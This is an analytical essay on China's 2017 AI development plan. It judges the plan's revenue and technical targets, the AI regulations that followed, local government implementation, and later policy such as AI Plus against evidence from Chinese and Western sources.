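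Government statisticians put off measuring the use of AI in other industries until "conditions mature". If they still have not started, there is no sound way to tell whether related industries reached 5 trillion yuan in 2025.

The word "core" can be used even more broadly. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under MIIT, put 2025 revenue in the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan, according to *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026). That is about four times the minister's figure, and closer to the plan's target for related industries than to its target for the core. By August 2026, nine years after the State Council set the targets, CAICT had led the drafting of two standards to define the sector and identify AI companies.

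### Why the industry total proves so little

A country can have a huge AI industry without having the best AI. Revenue rises when companies buy more servers or put an assistant into more phones, regardless of who invented the technology. The revenue figure also depends on how many times the statistics count the same product. Ding read the targets as gross output, which adds sales between industries to sales to final customers, and JST, Japan's science and technology agency, likewise calls the core figure "sales". On that basis, the statistics can count a chip when its maker sells it, again as part of a server, and again in the price of a cloud service.

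Models and frameworks, the layer closest to the plan's technical aims, made up only 7% of the total in 2025. Revenue can also understate technical progress, since a company may earn little from a good model if it lets anyone download it for free.

The total is also poor evidence that the plan caused the growth. In 2020 the industry grew by 12% worldwide and 15% in China, according to CAICT data in Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020* (2021). The models layer in China grew by 18% in 2024 and 189% in 2025, eight years after the plan. CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) credits the 2025 boom to the maturing of models such as those of DeepSeek, a private company, and Alibaba, and to the government's new AI Plus policy.

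A result three times the target also suggests that the drafters did not expect the growth, so it is odd to cite the target as proof of their foresight.

### Chinese models and the technical targets

Officials offered weak evidence that China had caught up in AI by 2020. That September, Wang Zhijun described China's image and voice recognition as world-class, but this did not show progress, because the State Council had already claimed in the 2017 plan that China led the world in both.

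The case that China met the 2025 target is much stronger, because that target required a world-leading level only in "some" technologies and applications. Bank of China's *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议* (2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models on major benchmarks shrank from 17.5% in 2023 to 0.3% in 2024. The 0.3% figure overstates how close the models were, because one of the benchmarks was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the leading models were by then getting most questions right, leaving little room for a gap.

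CAICT's January 2026 report lists five Chinese model families, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, among the leading ones at the end of 2025, but it credits Google's Gemini 3 with setting the new technical standard. It also notes that three Chinese companies had built models with around a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) without achieving a leap like that of OpenAI's o1, which made long step-by-step reasoning a central feature of language models. These reservations about Chinese models are somewhat more credible because CAICT belongs to a Chinese ministry.

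Chinese developers lead or come close in some areas. According to CAICT, DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm has become the most widely used method for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) in large models. Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that China had ranked first in the world for downloads of open-source models over the previous year. Chinese companies also run AI on a very large scale. In October 2025, ByteDance's cloud business was processing 30 trillion tokens a day, compared with Google's 42 trillion (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

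Chips are still a weakness of China's, as they were in 2017. CAICT's examples of the largest computing clusters are American, including Elon Musk's xAI cluster of 230,000 Nvidia chips. The institute reports that some Chinese chips can run DeepSeek's R1 model about as accurately as Nvidia's H800. This is a weak test, because a model should give much the same answers on any hardware that works properly. A buyer would care more about speed and cost.

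In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest American models, and the leading American companies have better ones that they have not released. So China has met the 2025 target for technologies and applications, at least in open-weight models. It is harder to say that China has achieved "major breakthroughs in basic theories". GRPO is an important training method, but most leading models, including Chinese ones, still build on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

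China has not yet met the 2030 target, but it is only a few months behind, which is a small gap with four years to go. The wording will also make it easy to declare success, since the target in the Chinese text is to reach a world-leading level only "on the whole".

### Lucero's prediction and the rules that followed

Triolo and Webster had praised the plan's attention to laws and ethics. Karman Lucero of Yale Law School was far less hopeful, arguing in DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (January 2020) that the plan might make it harder for China to regulate AI well.

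Lucero wrote that under Xi the Party had tightened its control over ministries, courts and private companies. Officials had reportedly reacted with "fear and paralysis", because doing nothing seemed safer than making a mistake. The plan added to the pressure by making AI politically important, but regulators of a new technology need to experiment and sometimes get things wrong. At least fifteen central agencies had helped draft the plan, and Lucero doubted that agencies with a history of infighting would cooperate on the rules.

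Lucero did not expect anyone else to fill the gap. Xi had overseen a crackdown on civil society groups, the courts were mostly protecting themselves from political risk, and local governments were experimenting less than they used to. As evidence of stagnation, Lucero noted that China had no national law on self-driving vehicle safety, while 40 American states had passed laws or issued executive orders about self-driving vehicles. Lucero said nobody could be certain why the rules were missing, and left open whether the Party would fix the problem.

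The first rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect two years later, in March 2022, and gave users the right to switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023 and required labels on content that might mislead people. Interim measures on generative AI came into force in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT.

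These rules are strong evidence against the prediction of paralysis. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued each set jointly with other agencies, including six for the generative AI measures. The regulators also showed some of the flexibility that Lucero thought they were losing. Their April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve it, and exempts systems that companies do not offer to the public in China. By March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 generative AI services, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. The Supreme People's Court also issued a guiding case that, as CAICT describes it, protects companies that collect data lawfully, use it reasonably and cause no harm.

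Political control, which Lucero treated as an obstacle to making rules, can also be a reason to make them. News feeds, deepfakes and chatbots all affect what people see and read, which the Party already wanted to control. The Cyberspace Administration, as Lucero noted, reports directly to the Party's Central Committee, so it probably had less to fear from acting than most agencies did.

Lucero's pessimism has proved more accurate about a general AI law, which would have to settle questions that are less obviously political, such as who pays when an AI system causes harm. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025, and China still has no such law in late 2026. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it consists mostly of promises to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen oversight.

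The 2025 target was only the "initial establishment" of laws and regulations, so China can reasonably claim to have met it, mainly through regulations. The missing law may reflect a choice rather than paralysis, because a government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly has good reason to prefer narrow rules that it can change within months.

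## How well the plan predicted what was carried out

The 2017 plan was a good guide to what Chinese ministries and local governments would do over the next few years, but not to which technology would matter most or which companies would lead. Local governments responded on a huge scale, though many officials had their own reasons for doing so. Since 2020, other agencies have overtaken the ministry that the State Council put in charge.

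### The first months

Part VI called for an advisory committee on strategy and for annual and mid-term evaluations, in addition to the MOST office and the leading small group above it. The plan assigned no tasks to companies, in keeping with its "market-dominant" principle. The government was to handle planning, policy support and regulation.

Officials set up the new bodies quickly. In their DigiChina paper *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) date the MOST office to September 2017. Fifteen other agencies took part, and three military organisations had seats. In November MOST announced the advisory committee, whose 27 members were mostly academics. Five came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics.

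MOST also named a "national team" of four companies, each to build an open platform for others to use. Alibaba was assigned smart cities, Baidu self-driving vehicles, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice recognition. All four were already working in these fields, and Triolo and Goodrich thought officials were "keen to take credit" for the work.

Triolo and Goodrich mainly argued that the government was building on private development that was already under way. Deals with Chinese AI start-ups had picked up in early 2017, months before the plan, and China received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI that year. The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, chose 14 AI projects to support in 2018, but most of the companies already had plenty of venture capital. They expected the state to matter more as a customer, once cities started buying AI systems. They also thought the state might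 close gaps in basic research and chips that companies would not close on their own.

MIIT turned the plan into product targets that are much easier to check than a "world-leading level". In its action plan of December 2017, which Triolo and Kania translated for DigiChina, the ministry wanted speech recognition in Chinese to reach 96% accuracy by 2020, and facial recognition to detect more than 97% of faces in complex scenes. It also wanted data-centre chips that could do 128 trillion calculations a second.

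The evaluations are harder to trace, and it is unclear whether officials ever published any. Outside researchers have had to judge the plan's progress from policy documents, interviews and private estimates.

### From the State Council to a Beijing laboratory

DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) describes how Beijing carried out the plan. In November 2018 MOST and the Beijing city government announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its backers included Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The city's science commissioner, Xu Qiang, said the Zhiyuan plan was meant to build an open-source platform, set up a joint laboratory, attract elite researchers and make Beijing a global hub.

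The academy's most prominent programme was to support 300 leading AI experts over three years. They would receive a generous stipend, funding and data, and could study anything not on an unpublished list of exclusions. Only four of the first 65 worked in the private sector. In May 2019, the academy's centre for ethics and safety released the Beijing AI Principles, one of the first sets of such guidelines from a Chinese organisation with government backing.

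All of this has some basis in the 2017 plan, whose aims include open-source platforms, top researchers and ethical codes. But the State Council did not specify an academy or a stipend, so MOST and the city had to decide what to create. DigiChina calls this a pattern of "top-down directives and bottom-up execution". It also notes that the Zhiyuan plan's success was hard to judge because officials had set no specific goals for it.

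Beijing is a favourable case because few other cities have comparable universities, companies or central support. The government did try to repeat parts of it in other cities. Part VI of the plan had called for "trials and demonstrations", and Beijing became the first national pilot zone for AI. Shanghai followed in May 2019, and that September officials announced plans for 18 more by 2023.

### What local governments wanted

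In his MacroPolo article, Sheehan described how local officials hoping for promotion could respond to the plan's headline goal with subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects. These local projects were not part of any ministry's master plan. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered each company that moved there 5 million yuan for research. A branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people through security cameras.

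Sheehan expected officials to waste tens of billions of dollars. He also thought the method would work better for expanding the industry than for research, because more money does not reliably produce breakthroughs. MacroPolo's *National Goals, Local Implementation* supports his view on research, since the selected local projects it maps focused heavily on applications.

Zeng, who used Chinese documents and interviews, gives local officials even more of the initiative, arguing that the State Council took existing local schemes and raised them to national policy. All 14 provinces that had issued AI plans in 2015 and 2016 issued new ones after July 2017, and some simply rebranded old plans to attract central support. But Guangdong, one of Zeng's examples, may have been following Beijing instead. It announced its plan for "intelligent manufacturing" in February 2016, nine months after the State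 Council had promoted smart manufacturing in its Made in China 2025 policy.

Zeng's figures on targets are stronger evidence of poor coordination. Eleven provinces set 2020 targets for the core AI industry that added up to 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai's target alone was 100 billion. If Beijing had been running a command system, it would presumably have divided its own target among the provinces. Zeng also quotes a Deloitte report's claim that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fakes seeking subsidies, but that range is too loose to treat as a measurement.

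Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh offer the most systematic evidence in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*. They compared the priorities in 580 provincial AI policies from 2017 to 2022 with the State Council's, in part by counting terms.

| Term | State Council's plan | Provincial AI documents combined |
|---|---|---|
| Competition or competitiveness (international or national) | 14 | 11 |
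| National security | 8 | 4 |
| Defence | 11 | 14 |

Provincial officials wrote mainly about local growth. When Anhui's officials mentioned competition, they meant competition with other provinces. Most references to defence came from places with large military industries, such as Shaanxi. Provincial officials also wrote far more about applications and companies than about basic theory, as one would expect from Sheehan's argument.

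These counts show what officials emphasised, but not that they disagreed with Beijing. Provinces don't run foreign policy or the army, so we would expect them to write about these subjects less often than the State Council does. A province that subsidises a chip factory to create jobs is still helping national security.

Khanal and colleagues also tried to explain why some provinces acted faster than others. They searched for combinations of conditions shared by provinces with the same outcome. The faster provinces seemed to combine strong companies, political influence and weaker universities. But only four provinces fitted this pattern, and one of them, Anhui, was the 18th of 24 provinces to issue a long-term plan citing the State Council's. Beijing was last, in May 2023, more than four years after it had founded its academy, so the date of a plan is a poor measure of what a local government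 has done.

The method could not account for Guangxi, a relatively poor region that issued 20 AI policies in the period. Its leaders hoped to make it a base for AI cooperation with South-East Asia, which gave them a local reason to adopt a national slogan. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu (2025) likewise describes local governments as pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, but notes that authority is more centralised in China than in the United States.

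### The case for central direction

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, sees much more direction from the top. Johnson traces a continuous line from the 2017 plan to a state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), through Xi's 2018 Politburo session and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and MOST. In May 2023 the city government called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Johnson reads the State Council's August 2025 AI Plus policy as the latest step. On this view, building general intelligence and spreading AI through the economy are two parts of one strategy, so evidence that officials care about applications doesn't count against their interest in AGI.

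The later evidence is good, since a city government that funds an institute for general AI and makes the subject an official goal is taking it seriously. The link to the 2017 plan is much weaker because it depends heavily on an ambiguous research topic, which DigiChina translated as "common AI data models" and Johnson reads as a reference to general AI. Yet Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the Chinese term for AGI, which is hard to reconcile with quoting that term from the plan. Johnson's reading of an MIIT meeting in June 2025 is doubtful too. Officials there contrasted 通用大模型 with models for particular industries, so "general-purpose models" is the natural translation.

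Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues more modestly that local autonomy worked as long as Chinese companies could get what they needed from abroad. When the United States restricted exports of strategic technology, Beijing tightened its control over chips and computing, while local governments and markets kept more freedom in areas where growth was the main concern. Bartley calls the result a hybrid and dates the change to 2022.

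This fits the evidence better than either extreme. The studies by Zeng and by Khanal and colleagues mostly cover earlier years, so they cannot rule out a later change. But some of Bartley's evidence is ambiguous. In July 2025 Xi criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries. Bartley takes this as a sign of tighter control, but it also suggests that local officials were still spending much as they pleased. Central priorities can also fail. The government wanted China to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at 30%.

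### From MOST to the NDRC

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. It argued that China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically behind and tighten control when they feel strong. The Ministry of Science and Technology was the key agency only in the first era, which ended in early 2020. The Cyberspace Administration then took the lead, because algorithms were choosing what hundreds of millions of people read and watched.

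The National Development and Reform Commission gained influence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when China's economy was weak and its AI companies were behind. It was the second of seven agencies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, and the order of signatures indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. In 2017, Triolo and Webster had called the science bureaucracy "waning". They were eventually right, but the plan first strengthened the Ministry of Science and Technology for a few years.

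Four eras are a small sample for inferring a cycle, and the latest one does not fit. Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Chinese AI has looked strong while the economy has looked weak, so the argument no longer leads to a clear prediction.

The State Council set out AI Plus in August 2025, with the NDRC coordinating it. According to CSET's translation of the policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), AI agents and a new generation of smart devices are to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy". Unlike the 2017 goals, these include no revenue target for the AI industry and no ranking against other countries. They repeat one weakness of the 2017 targets, because the State Council does not say in the policy what the percentages are percentages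 of.

Local governments responded to AI Plus much as they had to the 2017 plan. Even before the full policy came out, Liaoning province was aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The Carnegie Endowment also compares the rush by local governments and state companies to adopt DeepSeek's models with what followed the 2017 plan. One large difference is that the state no longer had a private investment boom to build on. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and many local governments were deep in debt.

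In China's 15th five-year plan, from March 2026, Triolo saw AI as the "organizing logic" of industrial change. This is close to the State Council's 2017 goal of making AI "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading by 2025.

### The forecasts in the text

Many of the plan's priorities have lasted, which is better evidence of its foresight than the government appointing a committee it had already announced. "Open-source and open", in DigiChina's translation, was one of the plan's four basic principles years before Chinese companies led the world in open-weight models, and AI Plus has its own section on open source. Medicine, farming, manufacturing and city management appear in both policies. The State Council also told officials to make full use of existing funds, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, the government did redirect its venture funds towards AI, including in inland regions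 where private investors were scarce.

The drafters did not foresee large language models. They put natural language processing last among eight "key general technologies" and expected progress in "grammar logic" and "deep semantic analysis". Elsewhere they placed language understanding at the centre of research on big data, but they did not anticipate that a single model trained on enormous amounts of text could do so many different jobs. Similarly, the chip targets MIIT issued that December list three mainstream types of neural network that the chips might support, but not the Transformer, which was then only months old. Few people anywhere foresaw these developments, but the omission hurt China, where ChatGPT came as a shock after years of heavy investment in AI.

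The plan also gave little warning of export controls. The State Council expected fierce international competition, yet it encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign ones and invited foreign companies to open laboratories in China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Triolo and Goodrich had come closer to anticipating this in February 2018. They wrote that China's big technology companies ran their AI on foreign chips, that the one state-backed maker of graphics processors was about ten years behind, and that Washington had already blocked the purchase of an American chip company. They also found that the Chinese government was investing more than $40 billion in memory chips and chip factories but making no serious effort to catch up in the processors that AI mostly used. The controls had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies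 had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

The State Council named no companies in the plan, so the plan can't be judged on whether it picked the right ones. MOST's national team only partly matched the companies that later led. Alibaba is among the leaders in language models, but so are DeepSeek and Moonshot, which did not exist in 2017. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund rather than a state programme, though the government has since become very protective of it. By 2025, officials in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening its potential investors and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff.
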